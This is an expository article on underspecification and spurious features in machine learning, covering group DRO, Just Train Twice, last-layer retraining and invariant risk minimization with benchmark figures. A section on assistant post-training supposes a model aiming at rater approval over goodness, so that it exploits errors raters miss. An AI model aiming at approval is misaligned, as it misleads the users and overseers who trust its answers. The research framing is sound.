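# Methods for disambiguating among hypotheses consistent with training data

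## What does it mean for several hypotheses to fit the same training data?

A machine-learning system learns a rule from examples, and the same examples often fit more than one rule. Suppose a developer wants a program to tell cows from camels, and in the training photographs every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A rule based on the animal's shape labels all the photographs correctly, and so does a rule based on the background. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses this example and points out that one more photograph, showing a cow in a desert and correctly labelled, is enough to separate the two rules.

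Underspecification occurs when several hypotheses fit the training data equally well but differ on new inputs. A hypothesis here is any function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns an answer. In the example, shape is the intended feature, the property that the developer wants the labels to track. The background is a spurious feature, another property that happens to go with the label in training. The intended feature can't be determined from the photographs and labels alone, because someone sorting landscapes could use the same ones and intend the background. So a method for finding the intended hypothesis has to use something besides the training labels.

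Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the drain that doctors inserted to treat it. A classifier trained on these X-rays can learn to detect the drain, and it then does worse on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

### Why a held-out test cannot choose

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM). Given n training examples, each an input x with a label y, it searches for the hypothesis f with the smallest average loss,

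(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where the loss ℓ measures how wrong an answer is. The developer then tests the result on held-out examples, which come from the same source but play no part in training. Both numbers estimate a single quantity, the risk L(f), which is the average loss over the whole distribution that the examples come from.

Lee and colleagues collect all the hypotheses that do well by this measure into a near-optimal set:

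F^ε = { f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ ε }.

F contains every function that the model could represent, and ε is a small number. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, L(f) is the error rate, so each hypothesis in the set errs on at most a fraction ε of inputs. Two hypotheses can give different answers only where at least one of them errs, so they disagree on at most 2ε of the distribution. With ε at 1%, that is at most two photographs in a hundred. A larger held-out set only measures the error rates more precisely. The bound doesn't cover photographs from other distributions, and the same two hypotheses may disagree on every photograph of a cow in a desert. Large disagreements therefore appear under distribution shift, when the inputs a model receives in use differ from those in training.

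Researchers had come across this problem in pieces before 2020. In that year two papers gave it a general form.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) starts with a textbook epidemic model in which infected people transmit a disease at rate β and stay infectious for D days. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Case counts from those weeks therefore determine β − 1/D but not β or D individually. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 1.2 with D = 1 both give growth of 0.2 a day, but infections peak at about 30% of the population in the first case and about 1.5% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues started the fitting procedure from different points, they got different parameters that fitted the observed infections identically but predicted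 peaks orders of magnitude apart.

They then trained 50 neural networks to classify images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, varying only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. On ordinary held-out photographs the networks scored 75.9% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a network's score on the ordinary photographs poorly predicted its score on the pixelated ones. A hundred versions of BERT, an early language model, agreed about equally well with human ratings of how similar two sentences are (correlations of 0.87 to 0.90). But the correlation between their gender associations for various jobs and the real share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. If the training data had forced a flaw on every model,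 all the copies would have shown it equally. The variation means that the data allowed different behaviours, and arbitrary choices in training determined which one each model learned.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this failure from one in which the spurious feature improves accuracy on the training distribution. For example, one skin-cancer classifier relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks may carry information that the rest of the image lacks, so the best-scoring hypothesis uses them, and the intended hypothesis can fall outside the near-optimal set.

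*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gave the field much of its vocabulary. Only some decision rules fit the training examples, and only some of those also pass a held-out test from the same distribution. A shortcut is a rule that does both but fails on a different kind of data, where the intended rule still works. In the paper's toy example, the training pictures show stars at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The two can be told apart by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, because the moons are smaller. A simple network learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes moved.

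### The pull towards simple features

Which hypothesis a neural network learns depends partly on simplicity bias, the tendency of training to produce simple functions. When a simple feature and a complex one both predict the label, the network usually relies on the simple one.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, showed how strongly networks can prefer simple features. They built images by stacking a handwritten digit on a photograph, zero always with a car and one always with a truck, so that either half was enough to give the label. The trained networks relied almost entirely on the digits, since shuffling these among the test images reduced performance to chance, while shuffling the photographs made practically no difference. On artificial data, networks relied on the simple feature even when it could reach only 95% accuracy and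 the complex features could reach 100%. Combining several networks trained in the usual way did not help either because, as Lee and colleagues note, each of them has the same bias.

A more recent account puts numbers on when a network should move from one feature to the other. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as data compression. A hypothesis costs K bits to describe, once. It also costs D extra bits for each training example, and D is larger the worse the hypothesis predicts the labels. With N examples the total is K + N·D, and the theory predicts that training arrives at the hypothesis with the lowest total. Setting the totals of a simple spurious hypothesis and a more complex intended one equal gives the amount of data at which the intended one takes over:

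N* = (K_intended − K_spurious) / (D_spurious − D_intended).

In experiments with coloured digits, the predicted switching points correlated at 0.976 with the points at which real networks switched features, although the networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sharp jump. In the cow and camel case, both hypotheses predict every training label, so the formula's denominator is zero and it predicts that no number of such photographs will make a network switch to the more complex hypothesis. More data of the same kind can even do harm. Marty and colleagues found that with enough examples, their networks abandoned the intended feature for a complicated spurious one that predicted the training labels slightly better.

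Language models also tend to learn whichever predictive feature is easiest. A word is often predictable from a familiar phrase, the style or the topic, and the loss drops as soon as the model picks up any one of these. A low loss therefore shows only that the model has found the easiest feature available, according to *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026). *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports a version of this problem in agents, which are language models that can call outside tools such as a search engine. Reinforcement learning taught them to call a tool in response to cues unrelated to whether it was needed.

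The usual response is to collect more varied data. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes this as the current approach for large language models, in the hope that the training set will cover all combinations of features. Geirhos and colleagues doubted that size alone would achieve this, because large datasets also contain systematic biases. New data help only if they include cases in which the features predict different answers.

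### Complete and incomplete correlation

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between incomplete and complete correlation. Under incomplete correlation, the intended and spurious features disagree on a few training examples. If most cows in the training set stand on grass but five stand on sand, a developer can find those five and give them more weight. Under complete correlation, the features agree on every training example, so the labels can't be used to tell the features apart and there are no exceptions to reweight.

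Most research on spurious features has studied incomplete correlation. Daniels and colleagues argue that complete correlation is especially relevant to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Their two cases are goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues an unintended goal, and easy-to-hard generalization, in which a model learns from easy problems and then has to work on hard ones.

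Researchers often use three datasets in which a spurious feature is incompletely correlated with the label. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds from another, so that 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. In CelebA, the task is to classify celebrities' hair as blond or dark from photographs, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Its writers often produced contradictions by adding a word such as "never" or "nobody", so negation became a spurious sign of contradiction.

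Sagawa and colleagues divided each dataset into groups, where a group is the set of examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Their results for ordinary training were these:

| Dataset | Training examples | Smallest group | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land | 97.3% | 60.0% |
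| CelebA | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 1,521 implied sentences with a negation | 82.5% | 65.7% |

The 56 waterbirds on land make up little more than 1% of the Waterbirds training set, so a classifier could get all of them wrong with little effect on its average accuracy. The networks fitted at least 99.9% of the training examples even in the worst group, but still failed on new examples of the same kind. A large enough network can fit a few exceptions one by one while still relying mainly on the background, so incomplete correlation makes the intended hypothesis identifiable only in principle.

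Waterbirds also makes the methods tested on it look better than they are. Its validation set, the held-out data that developers use to tune their settings, contains each kind of bird equally often on land and on water. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) found that tuning becomes unreliable when the validation data share the training correlation and contain only a handful of exceptions. Such validation data are more common than balanced data in fields such as medicine.

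### The same ambiguity in training an assistant

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. Developers typically begin with demonstrations, which are examples of good answers that the model learns to imitate. They then collect comparisons, in which a person or another AI system sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. They use the comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. Developers commonly fit the scores so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B equals 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). They then train the assistant further to produce answers that score highly. For some tasks, the reward comes from an automatic check instead, such as whether a computer program passes its tests.

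The training examples fit more than one account of what the assistant should aim at. Suppose a user asks whether two common medicines are safe to take together, and the training data favour an answer that is correct, clear and courteous. A good adviser would give that answer, a rater would approve of it, and people would expect it from a typical AI assistant. Goodness, rater approval and the assistant stereotype are three possible value targets, meaning things that post-training could lead a model to aim at. All three lead to the same answer on this request and a great many others. They favour different answers when, for instance, one answer contains a mistake that no rater would notice.

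Where the labels are the raters' own judgements, a model that aimed at rater approval would fit them slightly better than one that aimed at goodness, because approval matches the labels even when the raters are wrong, much as the ink marks matched the doctors' diagnoses.

In both the cow and value-target examples, choosing among the hypotheses requires information that the original labels lack. Five sources of this information are in use or under study, and each works only under a certain condition.

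| Extra information | In the cow and camel example | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Group labels | The developer marks the few cows on sand, and training concentrates on whichever group does worst (group distributionally robust optimization) | The training data must contain some exceptions |
| Several environments | Photographs come from several regions, and training looks for a pattern that holds in all of them (invariant risk minimization) | The link between animal and background must vary from region to region |
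| Unlabelled new data | Photographs from the place of use show where hypotheses disagree (the first stage of DivDis, the method of Lee and colleagues) | They expose the disagreement but do not say which side is right |
| Labels on disputed cases | Somebody labels a photograph of a cow in a desert | The intended hypothesis must be among the candidates, and the labeller must know the answer |
| A description of what is meant | The developer states that the label refers to the animal | The model must interpret the description correctly, and training must make it act accordingly |

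## What does training on the worst-performing group achieve?

Under ERM, a group that makes up 1% of the data has only 1% of the weight. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) takes the average loss within each group and minimizes the largest of these averages:

min_f max_g E_g[ℓ(f(x), y)].

E_g is the expected value over examples from group g. The developer estimates it from the training examples in that group, so every training example needs a group label. The trained model can be used on new inputs without group labels.

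The same objective has a second form,

min_f max_q Σ_g q_g E_g[ℓ(f(x), y)],

in which the weights q_g are at least zero and add up to 1. A set of weights describes one possible mixture of groups in the place where people will use the model, and training prepares for the worst mixture. That mixture puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss, because moving weight from a lower-loss group to a higher-loss one always raises the total. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) adopts group DRO for medical data in which different patients have had different combinations of tests. How common each combination is in the training data depends on what doctors happened to order, and that may change.

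A small example shows how the two objectives differ. Suppose that 95% of the training photographs show birds on the matching background and 5% show them on the wrong one. A rule based on the background has a loss of 0.05 on the majority and 2.0 on the minority. A rule based on the bird has a loss of 0.2 on both. The average loss of the background rule is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 2.0 = 0.1475, which is less than 0.2, so ERM selects the background rule. Group DRO compares the worst losses, 2.0 and 0.2, and selects the bird rule. (ERM would also select the bird rule if the minority made up more than about 7.7% of the data.)

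Without the minority, only one group remains. The background rule has a loss of 0.05 on that group and the bird rule has a loss of 0.2, so both methods select the background rule. Group DRO can only give more weight to exceptions that the training data already contain. There are no exceptions when the correlation is complete, and group DRO failed when Lee and colleagues tested it in that situation.

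### How the algorithm weights the groups

A simple way to minimize the largest loss would be to find the worst group at each step and train only on that. Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier algorithm of this kind unstable in some settings, so they adjust the weights gradually. Each step of their algorithm goes as follows:

1. Pick a group g at random, with the same probability for every group, and draw a training example (x, y) from it.
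2. Compute the loss ℓ on that example and multiply the group's weight q_g by exp(η_q ℓ), where η_q is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to 1.
4. Change the model's parameters θ by −η_θ q_g ∇ℓ. This is an ordinary gradient step with its own step size η_θ, scaled by the group's weight.

Suppose the model follows the background rule from the example, both groups start with a weight of 0.5, and η_q is 0.1. Each majority example multiplies its group's weight by about 1.005, and each minority example by about 1.22. If the model stayed the same, the minority's weight would reach 0.88 after ten examples from each group. In practice, the heavily weighted steps on minority examples push the model towards rules that work on the minority. When the minority's loss falls below the majority's, the weights start to move back.

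If the loss is a convex function of the parameters (roughly, bowl-shaped), the worst-group loss of the parameters averaged over training approaches the lowest possible value, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so the evidence that the algorithm works for them is experimental. The algorithm adds less than 5% to the training time for a given number of passes through the data.

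A developer could also set the weights in advance, for instance by sampling every group equally often. In the bird example this would be enough, since the background rule's average loss would rise to 1.025. For convex losses, some set of fixed weights always gives the group DRO solution, but finding them is as hard as solving the original problem. Sagawa and colleagues also constructed a non-convex case in which the best achievable worst-case loss is 0.6, but every choice of fixed weights leads to a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0. In their experiments, equal sampling came close to group DRO on Waterbirds and CelebA but did worse than ERM on MultiNLI.

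*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) found that discarding examples until all groups were the same size gave a worst-group accuracy only 1.7 percentage points below that of group DRO on average, and that finding the best model took a seventh of the time. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having the group labels, with the minimax objective adding a little more.

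### Why regularization is necessary

Once a network fits all its training examples, including the exceptions, its average loss and its loss on the worst-performing group are both close to zero, so group DRO has almost no loss left to reduce. When Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to this point with the usual settings, group DRO did no better than ERM.

They then tried two kinds of regularization, meaning restrictions that keep a network from fitting the training data perfectly. One was a much stronger penalty on the squared size of the parameters, raised from the usual coefficient of 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. The other was early stopping, which ends training after a few passes through the data. A restricted network has to get some training examples wrong, and the objective now determines which ones. Under the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM classified only 35.7%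 of the worst group's training examples correctly, whereas group DRO managed 97.5%. Test accuracy on the worst group followed the same pattern:

| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, usual settings, trained until it fits the data | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| ERM, strong penalty | 21.3% | 37.8% | no benefit from the penalty |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 84.6% | 86.7% | no benefit from the penalty |
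| ERM, early stopping | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, early stopping | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

Group DRO with early stopping improves worst-group accuracy over ERM with its usual settings by 26 percentage points on Waterbirds, 47 on CelebA and 12 on MultiNLI. When both methods use early stopping, the gain on Waterbirds is larger, from 6.7% to 86.0%, but this overstates what a developer would gain by switching, because early stopping makes ERM much worse on that dataset.

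Even that comparison slightly favors group DRO, since nobody had tuned the ERM models for their worst group. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) tuned ERM this way and reached worst-group accuracies of 72.6%, 47.2% and 67.9%, which leaves group DRO ahead by about 19, 42 and 10 points. These are still large improvements, and average accuracy fell by only 1 to 3 points in the early-stopping experiments.

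Regularization helps some groups more than others. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, group DRO's accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test data for the smallest group but only 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant the developer tunes. With C = 2, the best value they found on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 to the loss of the smallest group, the 56 waterbirds on land, and 0.03 to the loss of the largest, which has 3,498 photographs. The smallest group then counts as the worst one until its training loss is well below the others'. The adjustment raised worst-group test accuracy by 5.9 points on Waterbirds and 1.1 on CelebA.

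### Guessing the groups from a model's mistakes

Labelling the group of every training example is expensive, so Liu and colleagues use an ordinary model's mistakes as a rough substitute. Their method, Just Train Twice, first trains a network with ERM for a limited number of passes and records the training examples it gets wrong. It then trains a second network on the same data, with each recorded example repeated many times. The first network's training has to stop early, because a network that fitted the whole training set would make no mistakes.

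On Waterbirds, the recorded set included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. They made up 19.1% of the set, about sixteen times their share of the training data. Replacing every recorded photograph with a random one from the same group lowered the final worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points, so the mixture of groups in the set matters far more than the particular photographs. A similar method, CVaR DRO, recalculates throughout training which examples have the highest loss. It reached 75.9% on the worst group, compared with 86.7% for Just Train Twice, apparently because examples from other groups kept entering the high-loss set.

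Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO, averaged over the three datasets and a fourth made of online comments. It still relies on exceptions in the training data. If every bird stands on its usual background, the first network's mistakes cannot include a bird on the wrong background.

### Retraining only the last layer

Group DRO and Just Train Twice change how the whole network learns. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) argues that this is often unnecessary, because ordinary training already produces the intended feature but gives it too little weight.

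To test this, they trained networks with ERM on versions of Waterbirds and then replaced the backgrounds of the test photographs with plain grey. A network trained only on birds on matching backgrounds scored 38.4% on the worst group of ordinary test photographs and 94% on the grey ones, almost as high as a network trained on grey backgrounds from the start (95.5%). However, all of these networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which may have taught them about birds.

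Kirichenko and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiments with stacked images like those Shah and colleagues used. The upper half of each image showed a zero or a one, the lower half showed something harder to classify, and in one version the two halves agreed on every training example. The networks relied on the digit and got 0% accuracy on the worst group. The researchers then fitted a new classifier to the features computed just before the network's last layer, using examples in which all combinations were equally common. When the lower half showed other digits or clothes, the new classifier had high worst-group accuracy, so the network had learned the intended feature without using it. When the lower half showed cars and trucks, the intended feature could be recovered with high accuracy only if the network's training data included at least a few images in which the halves disagreed.

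Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), follows from this. The developer trains a network with ERM, discards its last layer, and fits a new one to a small set of examples with equal numbers from each group. Fitting the new layer is an ordinary logistic regression and takes minutes. Because the balanced set can include exceptions that the original training data lack, DFR can sometimes work even after training under complete correlation. In that case, the labels in the balanced set alone determine which feature the new layer uses, and the earlier training only has to make both features available.

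That last condition can fail because networks sometimes discard important information before the last layer, as Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*. They fitted the new classifier to features selected from all the layers and got significantly better worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

Kirichenko and colleagues compiled these worst-group accuracies, some from their own runs and some from earlier papers:

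| Method | Where it uses group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Nowhere | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation data, for tuning | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% |
| Groups cut to equal size | Training and validation data | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | Validation data, for tuning and retraining | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation data | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |

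### Tuning still requires group labels

Just Train Twice needs no group labels for training, but a developer must still choose how long to train the first network, how many times to repeat the examples it misclassifies, and how strongly to regularize. Liu and colleagues made these choices by measuring worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. When they tuned for average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy dropped from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Both of the lower figures are below those of ERM tuned with group labels. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* reports that every method tested got worse when tuned without group labels.

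A small number of labels can be enough. Just Train Twice still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with a tenth of the validation set (119 photographs), but fell to 76.0% with a twentieth. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that a developer who has such labels should train on them as well as tune with them, as DFR does.

The more basic difficulty, in my reading of these results, is one that Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

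Defining the groups requires knowing the spurious feature. The methods can therefore suppress a known shortcut, but they give little protection against one that nobody suspects.

Software can sometimes find the groups. Delzer and Bender tried Spectral Relevance Analysis, which clusters images by which parts of them influenced the classifier. It worked well when the spurious feature was the brightness of a plain background. When the task was to recognize blond hair and the spurious feature was gender, it produced no usable groups and often sorted the photographs by background colour instead. In a set of faces with a faint or bold watermark, only 20% of the images it assigned to one of the small groups belonged there.

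### Very small groups

The same study tested the correction methods under much harder conditions than the usual benchmarks. Most of its datasets had 800 training and 200 validation images, and the smallest groups had eight training and two validation images. With two validation images, a group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which makes tuning unreliable.

The results varied by dataset and method. One dataset contained artificial images of a square on a plain background, in which the square's brightness determined the label and the background's brightness was a spurious cue. Worst-group accuracy on these images was 1.8% before correction, 50.3% with group DRO and 4.8% with DFR. On the watermarked faces, group DRO lowered worst-group accuracy from 7.3% to 4.8%. On microscope images of ovarian follicles, where the smallest group had 93 training examples, it rose from 48.1% to 66.7%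 with group DRO and 70.8% with DFR.

These numbers probably understate what the two methods can do. To treat all methods alike, Delzer and Bender applied group DRO to networks that had already been through ordinary training, most of which fitted their training data perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues had found group DRO useless in that situation. DFR had to reuse training images, although its inventors recommend fresh ones, and most of the networks already classified all of those images correctly.

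The most consistent method in the study was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which had the highest average accuracy across groups on six of the nine datasets. It alters each image until the classifier changes its answer, and a teacher then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the method adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. This can work even under complete correlation, because it creates the exceptions that the training data lacks. But it also uses more information than the other methods, because the teacher could label the new images correctly. In these experiments, the teacher was a network trained on balanced data, which stood in for a human expert.

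### Groups that change from within

On the standard benchmarks, newer methods that use group labels have only modest room to improve. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, penalize a classifier for relying on directions in its feature space that separate examples of the same class by background. They report 91.4% accuracy on CelebA's worst group, against 89.0% for group DRO. Their lead on Waterbirds looks larger, 91.2% against 78.6%, but that group DRO figure comes from an earlier benchmark, and other papers report about 91% for group DRO. Differences in set-up between papers can evidently be larger than differences between methods.

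Group DRO has a clearer weakness when a group itself changes. Its objective allows for any mixture of the groups, but assumes that new examples within each group resemble the training examples. A few dozen photographs may represent their group badly. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, allow for this by adding a second maximum inside the first:

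min_f max_q Σ_g q_g E_g[ max ℓ(h(z′), y) ], where ‖z′ − z(x)‖ ≤ ε/√n_g.

Here z(x) denotes the features the network computes just before its last layer, h. Before each update, the algorithm shifts an example's features a short distance in the direction that increases the loss, then continues as in group DRO. The shift can be larger for smaller groups, because their training examples represent the group less reliably.

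To test the method, Jo and colleagues changed CelebA so that the blond men in the training set wore no glasses and those in the test set all did. Worst-group accuracy was 59.8% for group DRO and 72.1% for the new method. On the original CelebA data, where the blond men in the training and test sets are alike, the figures were 89.3% and 90.4%, so the usual benchmark barely reveals group DRO's weakness to changes within a group. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) tests a similar extension on predicting people's incomes and reports a smaller gain than on the altered CelebA, with worst-group accuracy of 8% for ERM, 56% for group DRO and 61% for the extension.

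## Can comparing environments show which pattern to trust?

Group DRO works only if somebody knows the spurious feature well enough to label it. Developers often know at least where each example came from, such as the country where a photograph was taken or the hospital that produced an X-ray. A batch of examples collected under one set of conditions is called an environment. A spurious feature may correlate more strongly with the label in one environment than in another.

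Suppose cows stand on grass in 80% of one country's photographs and in 90% of another's. A classifier trained on the combined photographs can learn that grass usually means a cow. Keeping the two sets apart shows that the link with grass varies by country, while a cow's shape identifies it equally well in both. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) use this example in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, where they propose keeping only the patterns that stay the same across environments. They note that shuffling all the data before training, a common practice, destroys the information needed to do this. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) connects the idea with truth in text. Someone could make "The capital of France is Berlin" very frequent in a training corpus by repeating it, but it still wouldn't hold across independent channels of information.

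Invariant risk minimization (IRM) splits a model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into an answer. It looks for features on which one and the same classifier is optimal in every environment:

min over Φ and w of Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), subject to w ∈ argmin_v R_e(v∘Φ) for every training environment e.

R_e is the average loss in environment e, and v stands for any classifier that could replace w. For the usual loss functions, the constraint means that examples with the same features must have the same average label in every environment:

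E_e[Y | Φ(X) = h] = E_e′[Y | Φ(X) = h].

If each country supplies equal numbers of cow and camel photographs, and its camels stand on sand as often as its cows stand on grass, then cows appear in 80% of the grassy photographs from the first country and 90% of those from the second. Because these percentages differ, the background fails the test.

A representation can be invariant across environments and still be useless. Tang and Liu (2024) propose a measure of invariance in *CRIC* and point out that a representation that outputs zero for every input gets a perfect score. The IRM objective includes a loss to rule out such solutions.

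### A cause and an effect

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the method with three variables. X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. For instance, X₁ could be exposure to a pollutant, Y the severity of an illness and X₂ a symptom. The task is to predict Y from the other two:

- X₁ is random, with variance σ².
- Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ².
- X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1.

In one training environment σ² is 10, and in the other it is 20. Least-squares regression, which minimizes the average squared error, gives these weights:

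| Variables used | Weight when σ² = 10 | Weight when σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ alone | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ alone | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| Both: weight on X₁ | 0.091 | 0.048 |
| Both: weight on X₂ | 0.909 | 0.952 |

Only the regression on the cause alone gives the same weight both times. Its rule, "predict X₁", also keeps working if X₂ loses its connection with Y, for example because a treatment suppresses the symptom.

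ERM on equal amounts of data from both environments puts a weight of 0.0625 on X₁ and 0.9375 on X₂. This rule fits the training data far better than the causal rule does. Its mean squared error is 0.92 in the first environment and 0.96 in the second, compared with 10 and 20 for the causal rule.

Treating the environments as groups and using group DRO doesn't help. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, worst-case training leads to a stationary point of some weighted average of the environments' losses. In this example, that average is lowest when the coefficient on X₂ is s/(s + 1), where s is the average of the two values of σ² under the same weighting. Since s is between 10 and 20, the coefficient is between 0.909 and 0.952. Group DRO puts all the weight on the noisier environment and arrives at 0.952. Group DRO could suppress the background in the bird photographs because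 some birds stood on the wrong background, but here X₂ is an excellent predictor in both environments, so no reweighting can stop the model from relying on it.

### Turning the constraint into a penalty

The constrained problem is hard to solve because checking a single representation requires finding its best classifier in every environment. A simpler method is to penalize the distance between w and each environment's best classifier, but this penalty keeps gradient-based training from reaching a representation that ignores X₂. If Φ multiplies X₂ by a small number c, the best classifier compensates with a large weight, which grows without limit as c approaches zero. The penalty therefore rises as the representation gets closer to ignoring X₂, then drops suddenly at c = 0.

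Arjovsky and colleagues use a different penalty in their practical version, IRMv1:

min_Φ Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ (∂R_e(w·Φ)/∂w at w = 1)² ].

Φ now produces the prediction itself, and w is a single number fixed at 1. The derivative measures how much the loss in an environment would change if the model scaled all its predictions there slightly up or down. It is zero when no rescaling would reduce the loss. λ sets the penalty's weight relative to the ordinary loss.

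In the example, the ERM rule would fit the first environment better if its predictions were about 1.5% smaller, and the second if they were about 0.8% larger. With half the squared error as the loss, the derivatives with respect to the scale of the predictions are +0.293 and −0.293. They cancel in the combined data, so ERM leaves the scale unchanged. IRMv1 squares each derivative before adding them, so they don't cancel.

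For a general rule aX₁ + bX₂, the derivative is

σ²[(a + b)² + b² − a − 2b] + b².

This can be zero for both σ² = 10 and σ² = 20 only if b = 0. Then a must be 0 or 1, and a = 1, which is the causal rule, has the lower loss. However, the ERM rule's summed loss is 14.1 lower than the causal rule's and its summed penalty is only 0.17, so the causal rule has a lower objective than the ERM rule only when λ exceeds about 82.

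The penalty can also be weak early in training. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) analyses a simple model whose prediction depends on the product of two weights. The IRMv1 penalty is fourth order in those weights, while the part of the ordinary loss that makes a feature grow is second order, so the penalty has almost no effect at first when the weights start near zero.

### Colored MNIST

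Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that they coloured red or green. The label indicates whether the digit is 0–4 or 5–9, but they flipped 25% of the labels at random. They then assigned one colour to each label and swapped the colours in 20% of the images in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

No rule based on the digit can exceed 75% accuracy, while a rule based on colour alone reaches 80% and 90% in the two training environments but only 10% in the test environment. The intended rule therefore fits the training data less well than the spurious one, as with the ink marks on the skin-cancer images.

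| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule that ignores colour | 75% | 75% |

IRMv1 came close to the model that never saw the colours. But *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella et al., 2021) points out that the IRMv1 settings in the original experiment were chosen partly by accuracy in the test environment, and the ERM settings were chosen arbitrarily. The result shows that IRMv1 can learn the digit rule, but a developer without test data might not find the settings it needs.

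### How many environments does it take?

Arjovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee for linear models. They assume that the label is a linear function of some hidden intended features plus independent noise. The model sees only d numbers, which are linear mixtures of these features and spurious ones. Let Φ be a linear representation of rank r, meaning that it keeps r independent combinations of the d numbers. If a classifier on Φ is optimal in at least

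d − r + d/r

sufficiently different training environments, it is optimal in all possible environments, including new ones.

With d = 100, this comes to 100 environments when r = 10 and 52 when r = 50. Environments are "sufficiently different" in the technical sense only if each one removes one more degree of freedom from the possible solutions. Two random halves of a dataset don't qualify, because they follow the same distribution. Dividing the data by an arbitrary variable creates differences, but may also introduce new spurious correlations or destroy the invariance.

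The theorem gives a sufficient number of environments, but fewer may be enough. Two were enough in the example with X₁ and X₂, and Colored MNIST also had only two for training. Arjovsky and colleagues call their bound pessimistic for this reason. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear models such as neural networks.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) are less optimistic in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. They study a classification problem in which each feature has a normal distribution whose mean depends on the label. This dependence is the same in every environment for the intended features but varies for the d_e spurious ones. For linear models, they show that IRM's best solution is the intended one if and only if there are more than d_e environments. With d_e or fewer, some mixture of the spurious features looks invariant and lowers the training loss.

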